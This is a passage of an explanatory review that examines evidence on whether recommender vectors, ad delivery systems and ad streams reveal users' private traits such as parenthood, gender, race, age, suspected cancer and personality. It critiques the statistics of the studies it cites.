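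The autoencoder recovered 73 of the 75 patterns (97%). A pattern counted as recovered if one of the autoencoder's directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the pattern's true direction, where 1 is a perfect match. Among older methods, independent component analysis recovered 59% of the patterns, clustering 52%, and principal component analysis none.

Finding a pattern's direction is easier than estimating how much of the pattern each person has. The autoencoder's estimates of these amounts had an average similarity of 0.58 to the true mixtures. A linear readout fitted to the true mixtures reached only 0.78, so some of the information was either missing from the vectors or not available to a linear method.

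This is good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, but the invented customers were made to satisfy those assumptions. Each one was a mixture of a few types, which real shoppers may not be. The researchers also shuffled the order of the purchases because the theory treats them as independent.

### New parents and recent movers

The test on real shoppers used data from 5,027 US consumers who had shared their purchase histories and answered a survey about life events. Kozaczuk and colleagues searched for people who had become parents in 2021 and for people who had moved home that year.

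They report two measures of success, AUROC and lift. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the trait ranks above a randomly chosen person who doesn't. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Lift measures only the top of the ranking. If 226 people are new parents, lift is the share of new parents among the 226 highest-ranked people, divided by the share in the whole population. A lift of 1 is no better than chance.

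The lift averaged 5.3 and the AUROC averaged 0.715 over the two searches. A baseline that compared the query with the text of each person's purchase categories had a lift of 2.1.

The average lift of 5.3 combines very different results for new parents and movers. Movers made up 21.5% of the people, so even a perfect search for them could not have a lift above about 4.7. The lift for new parents must therefore have been at least 5.9. They made up 5.2% of the people, so at least 31% of the top 226, or about 70 people, were new parents. If the search for movers did no better than chance, that share would be about 50%. Someone with no list of known parents could therefore produce a list in which roughly a third to a half of the people were new parents.

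The researchers made these vectors by counting each person's purchases in 1,864 categories over six-month windows and compressing the counts to 128 numbers, not by training a recommender on clicks. Because the windows started in 2021, the year of the event, the search could pick out new parents by the baby products they were buying. Detecting a current circumstance is very valuable to an advertiser, but it is easier than predicting a birth.

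The survey also asked about other events, such as divorce and changing jobs, but Kozaczuk and colleagues left these out because too few people reported them or because they did not correlate with changes in the categories people bought. This fits the argument that training, or in this case compression, keeps traits only to the extent that they show in behaviour. It also means that the 5.3 result is for events chosen partly because they showed up in purchases.

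### The demographic test

In the same paper, the researchers trained two recommenders, SASRec and BERT4Rec, on MovieLens 1M, broke down their vectors with an autoencoder of 1,024 directions, and searched for 14 groups defined by age, gender or occupation. No earlier step used these labels.

The average AUROC was 0.58 for SASRec and 0.60 for BERT4Rec. This means the search would rank a random person from the group above a random person from outside it about 6 times in 10, compared with 5 by chance. The lift was about 2, so the top of the list was better than the AUROC alone suggests. The text baseline had an AUROC of 0.54 and a lift of 1.28.

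These results are weak, but the vectors may contain more information than this search can find. A language model judges from each direction's name, such as "1990s B-grade sci-fi action", whether that taste is relevant to a group, such as people over 56, so the search will miss associations that nobody would expect. It also discards about a third of the MovieLens directions because the language model gave their names with low confidence, and it counts only evidence in favour of membership. A trained probe can use all 256 numbers, count some of them as evidence against membership, and learn from examples how much weight to give each.

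It is uncertain how much a trained method would improve on the zero-shot search. On the shopping data, Kozaczuk and colleagues also chose directions by their measured correlation with purchases in the target categories, and this did about as well as the zero-shot search. But they made that comparison for interests such as coffee and gardening, where a direction's name is a good guide to its relevance. Age and occupation are much harder to guess from the name of a film taste, so labelled examples should help more with those traits.

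Some of the MovieLens directions tracked how many films a person had watched rather than their taste, and the researchers relabelled them so that they wouldn't distort the searches. An ordinary probe could have the same problem. If younger people rate more films, a probe for age might measure little more than how active someone is.

Anyone who holds the vectors and the histories of some example users can now search for people by typing a description of them. Kozaczuk and colleagues acknowledge that a searchable vector "lowers the cost of inferring sensitive traits".

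### Does a readable direction affect the ranking?

All the results so far concern what someone can read from the vectors. In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) also tried changing what they found. They trained a matrix factorisation model on purchases from Amazon's fashion department, with 20 numbers per vector, and applied a type of sparse autoencoder called a Matryoshka autoencoder to the item vectors. It has to reconstruct each vector reasonably well from the autoencoder's first 5 directions alone, then from the first 10, and so on up to 50. This encourages the early directions to represent broad categories and the later ones finer distinctions.

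A language model labelled each direction based on the products that activated it most. Six of the 50 directions responded consistently to women's clothing, lingerie and shoes. Alfasi and colleagues then multiplied the activations on those six by 1.5 or 0.5 and recomputed the top 50 recommendations for 50 users.

Women's products made up 53% of the original recommendations. The share rose to 54% with the stronger activations and fell to 52% with the weaker ones, and about 97% of the recommended items stayed the same. One percentage point is about 25 of the 2,500 items. The changes went in the expected direction. Weakening the six activations especially reduced recommendations from categories such as bras and lingerie. Alfasi and colleagues conclude that the directions have a causal effect on the recommendations.

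That is probably right, but the effect is small, and they report no comparison with six random directions, so it's hard to say how much of the one-point change is specific to these six. Other directions may carry the same information, in which case halving these six would leave much of it in place.

The experiment also differs from the Amazon study, which decomposed the vectors of people, because a direction that responds to dresses describes products. Someone who often buys dresses for a partner or a daughter would score highly on the matching direction, and that score would be correct for recommending products. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a readable direction can influence a ranking, but it does not show whether the system represents the customer's gender separately from a liking for women's clothes.

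### Do the traits survive into the recommendations?

Few people can access a platform's user vectors, but many can see what it recommends to a user, over the user's shoulder or in a shared screenshot. If those recommendations reveal the user's age or gender, many more people could learn it than if only the vectors did.

Slokom, Özgöbek and Larson (2022), in *Gender In Gender Out*, tested whether a classifier could predict a person's gender and age from a list of 50 items alone. On MovieLens 1M, the classifier scored 0.496 for gender, against 0.419 for always guessing the largest group, and 0.234 for age, against 0.182. The researchers describe the result as a weak but consistent signal.

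For gender, that conclusion is less secure than it looks because of how the score, macro-F1, is calculated. For each group, F1 combines the share of the group that the classifier finds with the share of users it assigns to the group who belong there. Macro-F1 is the average over the groups. Suppose there are 1,000 users, of whom 717 are men and 283 are women. Calling everyone a man gives an F1 of 0.84 for men and 0 for women, so the average is 0.42. If a classifier instead labels 70 people as women and is right about 30 of them, it has found a real signal, since 43% of the people it picked are women, against 28% overall, but its macro-F1 is 0.50.

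But random guessing in proportion to group size also gives an expected macro-F1 of 0.50 for any trait with two values. When the recommender had no gender input, Slokom and colleagues' scores for predicting gender were between 0.486 and 0.496 on all three datasets. Those scores are compatible with either a weak signal or none.

They retrained the recommender with the trait as an extra input and checked whether the lists revealed more about that trait. On MovieLens 1M, the gender score rose only from 0.496 to 0.502. On a smaller MovieLens dataset, it rose from 0.486 to 0.535, but the age score fell from 0.242 to 0.222. Adding gender or age also made the recommendations slightly worse on MovieLens 1M. You would expect this if people's viewing histories already contained most of what those traits could contribute.

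Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, give clearer evidence because they vary the information available to the analyst. They trained a recommender on MovieLens 1M, took its top 20 films for each person, and reported accuracy. Their results tables compare classifiers but omit the majority-class rate, so the first row below uses the rate from Resheff and colleagues. The other rows give the best result in each setting.

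| What the analyst uses | Gender correct | Age band correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always guess the largest group) | 71.7% | 34.7% |
| ID numbers of the recommended films | 71.0% | 35.0% |
| The list and the recommender's item vectors | 73.8% | 37.3% |
| The list, extended with similar films, and film titles processed by a language model | 73.9% | 41.2% |
| The extended list and other users' viewing records | 76.4% | 46.5% |

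The analyst does no better than guessing with only the ID numbers. They contain no information about which films resemble each other, so the classifier has to learn what each film indicates from a few thousand people. The lists become useful once the classifier has some information about the films. The titles are public, so an outsider can get from 35% to 41% on age without access to the platform, but still needs a set of users whose lists and ages are known.

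The gains for gender are small, so they call for caution. The best results come from the setting where 90% of users have disclosed the trait. That leaves about 600 people to test on, so a difference of two percentage points is about 12 people. The gain of nearly 12 points for age is much less likely to be due to chance.

The best age result, 46.5%, is also slightly higher than the 44.9% that Resheff and colleagues got in 2018 by predicting age directly from user vectors. Age can therefore be predicted better than it was in 2018, but the recommenders and classifiers were different, so the comparison doesn't show that lists reveal more than vectors.

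Zhang and Liu report 65% accuracy for gender on a music dataset, 68% for gender on a dataset of news, videos and ads, and 24% for age on a book dataset. We can't judge whether the lists revealed anything without knowing the share of the largest group in each dataset.

### From MovieLens to live platforms

Nearly every demographic result here comes from MovieLens. The users in its 1M dataset joined the site in 2000, more than 70% of them are men, and they average about 166 ratings each. The platforms that people worry about have much longer records, up to tens of thousands of events per person in Meta's ad models. More behaviour per person should make it easier to tell groups apart, so the MovieLens scores probably understate what a large platform's vectors contain. This is an extrapolation, and it might not hold if a film catalogue divides people by age and gender more sharply than a feed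 does.

Companies run probes on their own vectors. *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity* (2026) describes user vectors from Alipay, the Chinese payment app, built from up to 270 days of payments and app use. The evaluation covers 50 classification datasets with half a million users in each, about 80 times as many as in MovieLens 1M. The paper calls the underlying data non-sensitive, but the same method would work equally well for predicting age or pregnancy.

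*LUMOS* (2025), which presents a large model of user behaviour, fits simple logistic regressions to its user vectors for five tasks, labelled only Task 1 to Task 5 in the results table. The AUROC scores range from 0.98 down to 0.44. The lowest is worse than chance, although the table lists it as a 4% improvement over a model trained on a single task. These results show that production-style vectors can be very informative about some things and useless for others, but because the tasks are unnamed, they don't show which traits the vectors reveal.

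A new baby would be a better test than age of whether a system infers facts about its users, because several live systems take age as an input. None of the published input lists described above includes the arrival of a baby, advertisers care about it a lot, and the shopping data suggest that it is among the easiest life events to detect. A house move would be less useful because the location field would reveal it.

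## What do delivered ads show about what the ad ranker has learned?

Outsiders can't fit a probe to the vectors in Meta's or Google's ad rankers, but anyone who buys a Facebook ad can see roughly who saw it, because Facebook breaks down the audience by age, gender and region. If an advertiser asks for all adults and the ad goes mostly to men, something in the delivery process has sorted people by gender or by something correlated with gender. It is hard to tell whether the ad ranker did this.

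### Ads bought as experiments

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent over $8,500 on Facebook ads to see who the ads would be shown to. They targeted US adults of all genders and ran the ads they were comparing at the same time with the same budget. On average, the bodybuilding ad's audience was more than 75% male, and the cosmetics ad's audience was more than 90% female.

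Budget alone can also skew an ad's audience. In one experiment, the same ad reached an audience that was over 55% men on very low daily budgets and under 45% men on high ones. This is probably because other advertisers pay more to reach women, so a low-budget ad loses many of the auctions for women. This skew doesn't come from the ranker's predictions about the ad. Comparing two ads that run at the same time with equal budgets removes it, because both ads face the same competitors and the same people are online.

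Viewers' reactions could still explain who was shown each ad. Perhaps men clicked the bodybuilding ad more in its first hour, and the system then showed it to more men. The ranker would have learned something about that ad, but it would not need to have learned beforehand which people like such pictures. To test this, Ali and colleagues made images 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but the file still contained the whole picture. They used five stereotypically masculine and five stereotypically feminine pictures, each in a visible and a near-invisible version, and kept the headline, text and link the same.

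When the ads were open to all US adults, the audience was about 58% male for the masculine pictures and about 44% male for the feminine ones. With smaller audiences built from random phone numbers, the figures were 43% and 39%. In both cases, the near-invisible pictures reached statistically the same audiences as the visible ones.

In the control, viewers saw only a white square, so their reactions to the picture can't explain the result. A human reviewer at Facebook would have seen the same square, so software must have read the image, and the system must already have associated that kind of image with an audience containing more men. In another test that supports this, they swapped the pictures on two running ads after six and a half hours. Within an hour the gender proportions had reversed, with no significant change in how often men or women clicked.

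The experiment doesn't show that the system inferred anyone's gender. Facebook users report their gender, so the ranker could have combined that field with a learned association between men and gym pictures. Race is more informative because Facebook didn't ask users for it.

Facebook doesn't report an ad's audience by race either, so Ali and colleagues used public voter records from North Carolina. They uploaded lists containing white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another, then inferred the audience's racial makeup from Facebook's breakdown by region. An ad for the year's top country albums reached an audience that was 80% white. The figure was 13% for hip-hop albums and 45% for a general list. Ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white, while ads for janitor jobs reached one that was over 65% female and over 75% Black.

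The job ads used only one arrangement of regions, so a regional difference in who wants which job could look like a racial one. Each housing ad also ran with the regions reversed, which removes that problem, and the audiences still ranged from 51% to 72% Black. This is good evidence that the system had learned something correlated with race. It need not have learned to represent race itself, since learning who likes country music would be enough to explain the results for the albums.

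The size of a skew is a poor guide to how much the ranker has learned, because auctions magnify small differences. Suppose an ad bids $2.00 per click and needs a score of 10 cents to win. If the ranker predicts a 5.5% chance of a click for men and 4.5% for women, the ad's scores are 11 cents and 9 cents. It wins every auction for men and none for women, so a difference of one percentage point produces an entirely male audience. In real auctions the score needed to win varies, which weakens the effect, but a 90% male audience still doesn't mean the ranker predicted that men were nine times as likely to click.

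A higher response rate when the ranker chooses the audience would be more direct evidence of what the ranker has learned. *Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising* (2024) offers a rough comparison. Ads in the main experiment averaged 0.22 likes per view, compared with 0.12 in a separate run of 1,200 simultaneous ads, for which Meta had warned that it could not optimise the audience. The gap is only suggestive, because the two runs differed in other ways and some optimisation may have stayed on in the second.

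### Audits since 2019

*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) applied the paired method to schools whose student bodies differ by race. Even when the ads used neutral pictures, delivery followed the racial make-up of the schools in most comparisons. For one pair of schools, the skew was too small to be significant with one of the two audiences. Since the pictures were neutral, the system must have used other information, such as the identity of the school.

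The campaign group Global Witness tested job ads in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa. KVIA, a Texas television station, reports that ads for mechanics went mostly to men and ads for preschool teachers mostly to women. A lawyer for the Dutch complainants, interviewed in October 2026 for Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, said the ads were for real vacancies and used gender-neutral pictures and wording.

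Two official bodies have since ruled against Meta. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* describes a Dutch opinion of 18 February 2025 that found indirect discrimination by gender. The French Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion that October, which Meta rejected, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The rulings add little about the mechanism. The Dutch body put the burden of proof on Meta and faulted it for failing to show that its algorithm does not discriminate.

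In the newest audit, *Into the Unknown* (2026), Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that used Google Search ads to promote help for small businesses. The agency wanted an audience that was half male and half female, but in 2024 its ads went disproportionately to users whom Google labelled male. Corpus and Koenecke list three possible causes of skew: predicted relevance, competition for particular groups, and real differences in how often groups engage. Search campaigns add another, because the ads appear only to people who type certain words, and men may type them more often. Without a paired ad for comparison, we can't attribute the skew to any of these causes. The gender labels are also partly Google's guesses from browsing behaviour, and some users have no label.

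Meta's remedy for skewed delivery may reveal more about its vectors than the audits do. Meta built a Variance Reduction System under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing ads. While an ad runs, the system compares its audience with the people who were eligible to see it, then raises or lowers the ad's bids so that the two groups match more closely in gender and estimated race. For gender, the settlement requires a gap of no more than 10 percentage points on 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views.

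Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that the module that adjusts bids receives the latest measurement of the ad's skew and an embedding that summarises the viewer, but not the viewer's gender or race. They ran the same ads with and without the system and found that it reduced the skew.

If the module raises bids for the group that has seen too little of the ad, and relies only on the embedding to do so, then the embedding must contain information about gender and race. In effect, Meta would have trained a probe for these attributes and used its output to adjust bids. That is the most natural reading, but it isn't certain. Raising bids for everyone would also help an ad reach more people whom the ranker had scored low, which could reduce skew without telling the groups apart. Published information about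 the module doesn't specify whether gender was an input to the embedding.

### Separating the advertiser from the ranker

In an audit, the researchers choose the targeting. The ads in an ordinary feed reflect both the advertisers' targeting and the ranker's predictions.

Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023), in *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, measured how much targeting advertisers specify. For three months they collected the ads that 132 US Facebook users saw, along with Facebook's explanation for each. Of the roughly 32,600 ads they categorised, 49.7% were targeted by age, 26.9% by interests and only 12.1% by gender. 25.6% used "custom audiences", which include customer lists uploaded by the advertiser, and 21.2% were open to every US adult.

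The last group provides a rough natural experiment because the advertisers didn't exclude any adults. In this group, the share of financial ads of kinds that regulators or Facebook treat as sensitive was 4.6 percentage points lower for women than for other participants. Older participants saw more clickbait. Delivery therefore seems to produce some of the skew by itself.

The comparison is limited because Ali and colleagues couldn't see budgets, and because an untargeted ad still competes against ads aimed at particular groups, so prices can shape its audience. The sample is also too small for fine distinctions. Black participants saw more clickbait, by an estimated 1.3 percentage points across all ads and 1.1 points among untargeted ads, but the second estimate was less precise and only the first was significant. Ali and colleagues conclude from this that Black participants saw more clickbait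 only when advertisers targeted them, even though the two estimates are almost the same.

The line between targeting and learned delivery isn't always clear. An advertiser can upload a list of customers and ask Facebook to find similar people, which Facebook calls a lookalike audience. In the data this counts as the advertiser's targeting, but Facebook's model picks the people. Advertisers in the study used lookalike audiences more often than lists of named individuals.

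### Guessing a person from the ads alone

In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026) asked how much an observer could learn about someone from only the ads on their screen. Their data came from Australian volunteers who installed a browser plugin between 2021 and 2023 and answered questions about themselves. After filtering, the dataset contained 435,314 ad views by 891 Facebook users.

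A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, guessed each person's traits in three stages. It first described each ad in words. Then it used the descriptions from each browsing session to guess the person's traits and wrote a short summary of its reasons. Finally, it used all of the person's summaries, in order, to make an overall guess. It had no training on users whose traits were known. Chen and colleagues also ran a version with a prompt about Australian society, so most of the model's results below are ranges across the two versions.

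The main baseline always guesses the largest group in the Australian population, based on the census or, for party, an election survey. This baseline is weak because the volunteers were not typical Australians. On gender, with two possible answers, it scores 36.5% because it always guesses "woman" and most of the volunteers were men. Always guessing "man" would score 63.5%. For each trait, the last column gives the score from always guessing the most common answer among the volunteers.

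| Trait | Language model | Population guess | Always guess the volunteers' largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 74.9–76.4% | 36.5% | 63.5% |
| Age (seven brackets) | 40.8–41.2% | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| Education | 44.4–44.9% | 21.8% | 42.0% |
| Employment | 62.0–62.5% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Party preference | 39.9–41.6% | 3.1% | 37.1% |
| Income | 9.0–9.1% | 9.3% | about 16% |

Against the harder baseline, the gain for gender is 11 to 13 points instead of about 40, which still removes about a third of the errors. The reported accuracy and macro-F1 imply that the model correctly classified nearly every woman but only 61–63% of the men. Its guesses of "man" were therefore almost always right, while its guesses of "woman" were right only about 60% of the time.

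The most impressive result is for age. The model picked the right age bracket twice as often as either baseline. Its standard version missed by 0.85 brackets on average, and most brackets are ten years wide. Always guessing 45–54, the middle of this group, would miss by 1.63 brackets.

The model's lead over the 3.1% baseline for party preference overstates its skill, because that baseline always guesses the Liberal–National Coalition, which only 28 of the 891 volunteers supported. Always guessing Labor would come within three to five points of the model. The model's macro-F1 was 24–26%, against an expected 20% for random guesses in proportion to group size, so the ads may contain a weak political signal. For income, the model picked the right bracket less often than a constant guess would. It missed by 2.7 brackets on average, against 3.1 for the population guess, so it could estimate income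 only roughly at best.

Chen and colleagues also argue that a single session is enough for useful profiling. Over all 63,864 sessions, which averaged about seven ads each, Gemini 2.0 Flash got gender right 59% of the time and missed age by 1.64 brackets, no better than the constant guess. On a sample of 100 sessions, GPT-5 got gender right 76% of the time and six human judges averaged 74%, compared with 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These results support the claim for gender when a stronger model is used, though a sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of several percentage points.

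It is unclear how much of this comes from the ad ranker, because the analysis pools targeted and untargeted ads. The ads reveal age better than any other trait, and age was also the trait that advertisers in the US panel specified most often. A model could therefore predict age well mainly by recognising which age groups advertisers had targeted. Few US advertisers specified gender, so if Australian advertisers behave similarly, the gender signal is more likely to come partly from delivery. Some shops also target ads at people who have visited them, and these ads can reveal a lot about a person without any prediction by the ranker. Repeating the analysis on untargeted ads alone would help separate these explanations.

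### Google's ad system and suspected cancer

The studies above test for traits that no one asked the platforms to find. In *Screening for cancer using a learning Internet advertising system* (2018), Elad Yom-Tov, a researcher at Microsoft, instead set an ad system to look for a medical trait without specifying the trait. Google lets advertisers report which visitors later bought something, and its system learns to show the ad to people who are likely to buy. Yom-Tov reported a "purchase" whenever someone's answers to a medical questionnaire suggested cancer.

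The ads appeared to people who searched for phrases such as "symptoms of" or "signs of" lung, breast or colon cancer. They linked to a questionnaire that British doctors use to decide whether a patient should see a specialist within two weeks. A budget of $15 a day was too small to show the ads for every matching search, so Google's system had to select which searches would get them. Over four weeks in May and June 2018, it showed the ads to 70,586 people. Of those, 6,484 clicked and 1,049 finished the questionnaire.

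The share with suspected cancer rose from a level the paper calls "negligible" to an average of 11% over the last ten days. In *This ad may save your life*, a blog post about the study, Yom-Tov puts the starting rate at under 1%. "Suspected" refers to the questionnaire result, since the study had no diagnoses.

Yom-Tov gives three different descriptions of what the 11% is a share of. In the published abstract of *Screening for Cancer Using a Learning Internet Advertising System* (2020), it is a share of the people selected to see the ads. That can't be right, because about 27,000 people saw the ads in the last ten days, and 11% of that is more people than finished the questionnaire in the entire study. At one point in the 2018 paper, it is a share of the people who clicked. If people finished the questionnaire at a steady rate, that would mean about three-quarters of those who finished in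 those ten days had suspected cancer. In the blog post, it is a share of the people who finished the questionnaire. This is the only plausible version, and it makes the 11% about 45 people.

Google's system was therefore optimising the number of reported "purchases" within the budget. It had no information about cancer beyond the searches, the ads and a yes or no for each reported result. Yom-Tov concludes that it learned to identify people with suspected cancer from their past searches. That is possible, but simpler explanations also fit the results.

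Google's system could have favoured some search phrases over others, since a person who types "signs of lung cancer" may have more symptoms than one who types "lung cancer quiz". It could also have shifted towards certain ages or countries. The ads ran in dozens of countries, and the blog post says the questionnaire covered demographics as well as symptoms. It also says the system learns from users' interests, locations and demographics. Favouring one cancer over the others can't explain the result, because the final rates were similar for all three.

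Yom-Tov's first study, on Microsoft's search engine Bing, gives some support to the idea that past searches help. A classifier used up to three months of searches, plus age and gender, to predict 308 people's questionnaire results. Its AUROC was 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.74 for colon cancer alone but 0.50 for breast cancer. The most useful words included "pain" and "diet", and also "college", "boots" and "movie", which Yom-Tov suggests may mark particular demographics or habits.

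Google's system had at most a few dozen positive cases to learn from when the rate began to rise, which makes the simpler explanations more likely. A few dozen cases are enough to learn that one phrase or age group does better than another. The system could have learned a pattern across people's whole search histories from so few cases only if its user vectors already separated people with symptoms from people without them. Google may have had such vectors, but the experiment's results can be explained without them.

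There was also no parallel campaign without the medical signal, so we can't be fully confident that learning caused the rise. A better test would run two campaigns at once, identical except that one reported real questionnaire results and the other random ones, and compare people of the same age and country who typed the same phrase. If the first campaign still found more suspected cancer among them, Google's system would have to be using something about those people besides their age, country and search phrase.

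## Do these systems capture personality, mood and susceptibility?

People who worry about recommenders and ad rankers often worry less about age or gender than about intimate facts, such as whether someone is anxious, miserable this evening or easy to sell to. A claim that a platform "knows" such a fact can mean one of three things. The weakest version is that someone could predict the trait from the data the platform holds. A stronger version is that the platform's own vectors encode the trait, so a probe could read it. The strongest is that the system acts on the trait, and would show the person something else if that part of the vector changed. Each version needs its own evidence, and there is much more for the weakest than for the strongest.

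These traits are harder to study than age because profiles don't record them, so researchers have to persuade people to fill in questionnaires. But if a probe found neuroticism in a platform's vectors, it would be hard to argue that an engineer had added it as an input.

### Personality from Facebook Likes

Psychologists usually describe personality with the Big Five scales: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) tested how well Facebook Likes predict a person's scores on these scales. The data came from 58,466 US volunteers who had shared their Likes through a Facebook app called myPersonality. Most had also taken a 20-question personality test.

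The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 things people had liked, with a 1 for a Like and a 0 otherwise. They compressed each row to 100 numbers and used linear regression to predict the test scores from those numbers. They then measured the correlation between predicted and actual scores for people they had left out of the fitting. The last column below converts each correlation into the chance that the predictions put two random people in the right order, where guessing gives 50%. The conversion is approximate because it assumes the scores follow a bell curve.

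| Trait | Correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.75 | 77% |
| Openness | 0.43 | 64% |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 63% |
| Intelligence | 0.39 | 63% |
| Other three personality traits, life satisfaction | 0.17–0.30 | 55–60% |

These signals are real but far too weak to infer much about one person from them. Even for openness, the predictions account for only 18% of the variation in scores.

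Kosinski and colleagues argue that Likes are roughly as informative about openness as the personality test itself. Predictions from Likes correlated with test scores at 0.43, while the scores of people who took the test twice correlated at only 0.50. That low retest correlation is partly due to the test's length, about four questions per trait, but a noisy test also makes the predictions look less accurate than they are. If all the disagreement between two sittings is random error, the predictions correlate with the underlying trait at 0.43/√0.50, or about 0.61, and a single sitting of the test correlates with it at √0.50, or about 0.71. The claim therefore holds up reasonably well for openness. For the other personality traits, the predictions' correlation with test scores was only about half the test's retest correlation.

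Most of the information came from popular Likes with no obvious connection to the trait. People who liked Hello Kitty, for example, tended to be high on openness and low on conscientiousness. A single Like had a little predictive value, and each additional Like added less.

Likes are deliberate and, at the time, were public by default, so they might reveal more than passive behaviour does. *Just the Way You Are* (Anderson, Gil and colleagues, 2021) also found a link with personality, using data closer to a recommender's log. The data covered three months of listening by 5,808 Spotify users, or about 3,000 songs each. It is therefore fairly safe to say that the records platforms keep can predict personality to some extent, and openness and extraversion better than other traits.

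### Is personality in the vectors?

The 100 numbers that Kosinski and colleagues computed for each person are close to a simple recommender's user vector. They used singular value decomposition, which finds the vectors for people and Likes whose dot products best reproduce the table of who Liked what. This is matrix factorisation with every blank counted as a zero. Their regression therefore amounts to a probe of a simple recommender's vectors, although nobody used them to recommend anything.

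This makes it likely that user vectors in general contain some personality information, but it is less clear how much a modern ranking network keeps. Extraversion may be redundant once the vector encodes a taste for party photos, just as parenthood can be once it encodes an interest in baby products. A probe could still recover some information about extraversion from the taste for party photos.

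Few researchers can check whether these systems capture personality, mood or susceptibility, because the usual research datasets contain no psychological measurements. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) points out that two widely used recommender datasets, MIND and KuaiRec, record what people clicked but nothing about their personality or attitudes. Its experiments use OPeRA, which links Amazon shopping sessions to personality tests for only 46 people. With a sample that small, a measured correlation of 0.43 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.16 to 0.64. A probe would probably miss signals as weak as some of those in the table.

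### Would a recommender gain from being told?

Researchers can test indirectly whether a recommender's user vectors capture personality by adding each person's personality scores as an extra input and checking whether predictions improve. If they do, the vectors were missing something useful. If they don't, either the vectors already contained whatever personality contributes or personality doesn't help predict these choices, and this test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

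Lu and Kan (2023) ran this test on three datasets in *Improving Recommendation Systems with User Personality Inferred from Product Reviews*. For two of the datasets, they used commercial software to estimate people's Big Five traits from their Amazon reviews, because the myPersonality project had closed in 2018. The third was a version of MovieLens in which 678 people had answered a personality questionnaire. The recommender was a small neural network with 16 numbers per user. In the control condition, each person got a random personality label. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and are higher when the item the person chose is nearer the top of the first ten recommendations.

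| Dataset | Ratings per person | Random personality | Best result with real scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 5 | 0.660 | 0.848 |
| Music | 16 | 0.171 | 0.189 |
| Films (questionnaire) | 500 | 0.504 | 0.511 |

The 28% improvement on beauty products is large, but there are reasons to doubt that personality caused it. That catalogue has only 85 items, and the chosen item was in the top ten about 97.5% of the time with or without personality. Lu and Kan computed the personality scores from all of a person's reviews, which may have included the review of the item the recommender had to predict. The control is also too easy to beat, because it gives each person only one of five labels, while the best version gives each person five numbers, which could roughly identify them. Shuffling the real profiles among people would have been a fairer comparison.

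The film result is more informative because the personality scores came from a questionnaire. The gain was about 1%, and one of the three ways of adding the scores produced worse recommendations than random labels did. The recommender had 500 ratings per person, which could already have given it most of the information that personality would add. Gains are smaller in the datasets with longer histories, which fits this explanation, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to settle it.

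Some recent systems use the vocabulary of personality without measuring personality. *Ocean4Rec* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on viewing logs from Samsung televisions. A language model uses each programme's description to score the programme on five scales named after the Big Five personality traits. A person's profile is the average of the scores for programmes they recently selected, weighted towards the most recent. The system then reorders the recommender's candidates using the recommender's original score, the match between the person's profile and the programme's, and how new the programme is.

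This improved ranking by 7.6% with one underlying recommender and 61.5% with another, compared with an ordering that used only the original score and newness. The starting scores were very low, and without the newness term the personality-style match made the first recommender's ranking worse. The gain shows that the underlying recommenders had not captured something about programme content or recent viewing. Someone who watches tense dramas gets a high neuroticism score here whether or not they are nervous, and Kim and colleagues write that the profiles are "not a claim of psychological assessment". *PerFairX* (2025) has the same limitation, since it derives its Big Five scores from people's genres, ratings and activity.

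Recommenders can also be more accurate for some personalities than others without representing personality. Wang and Chen (2021) cite earlier work in which several algorithms made more accurate recommendations for people low in openness and high in agreeableness. *PUB* (2025), which used simulated users, reports the same pattern for those two traits. Conscientiousness went with less accurate recommendations in the earlier work but more accurate ones in the simulation. A simple explanation for openness is that people who like novelty have more varied histories, so their next choice is harder to predict. This would happen even if no direction in the system's vectors represented openness.

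### Ads matched to personality

The best-known evidence that personality matters for advertising comes from three Facebook campaigns described in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). Facebook let advertisers target people by their Likes but not by personality, so the researchers used the myPersonality data to pick Likes that were typical of introverts, such as "Stargate", and of extraverts, such as "Making People Laugh".

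The first campaign advertised a British beauty shop to women. Half of the ads were written for extraverts and half for introverts, and each audience got both kinds. The ads reached 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. About 15 in 100,000 women bought something when the ad matched their audience, compared with about 10 in 100,000 when it didn't. This difference of about five purchases per 100,000 people reached is the source of the widely quoted 50% increase. Matching had no effect on clicks.

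The second campaign promoted a crossword app with ads written for people high or low in openness. People who got a matching ad were 1.38 times as likely to click and 1.31 times as likely to install the app, and nearly all of the effect on installs came from the low-openness audience. For the third campaign, Matz and colleagues used a games company's existing audience, found that it leaned towards introversion, and replaced the company's usual text ("Ready? FIRE!") with a calmer one. The calmer text got about 30% more clicks and 15% more installs. Better copy could explain part of that increase, although their additional analyses suggest that it doesn't explain all of it.

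In a 2018 reply, Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected that Facebook's delivery system confounds the comparison. The researchers chose the audiences, but Facebook's ranker determined which members of each audience saw each ad, and its selection depends on the ad.

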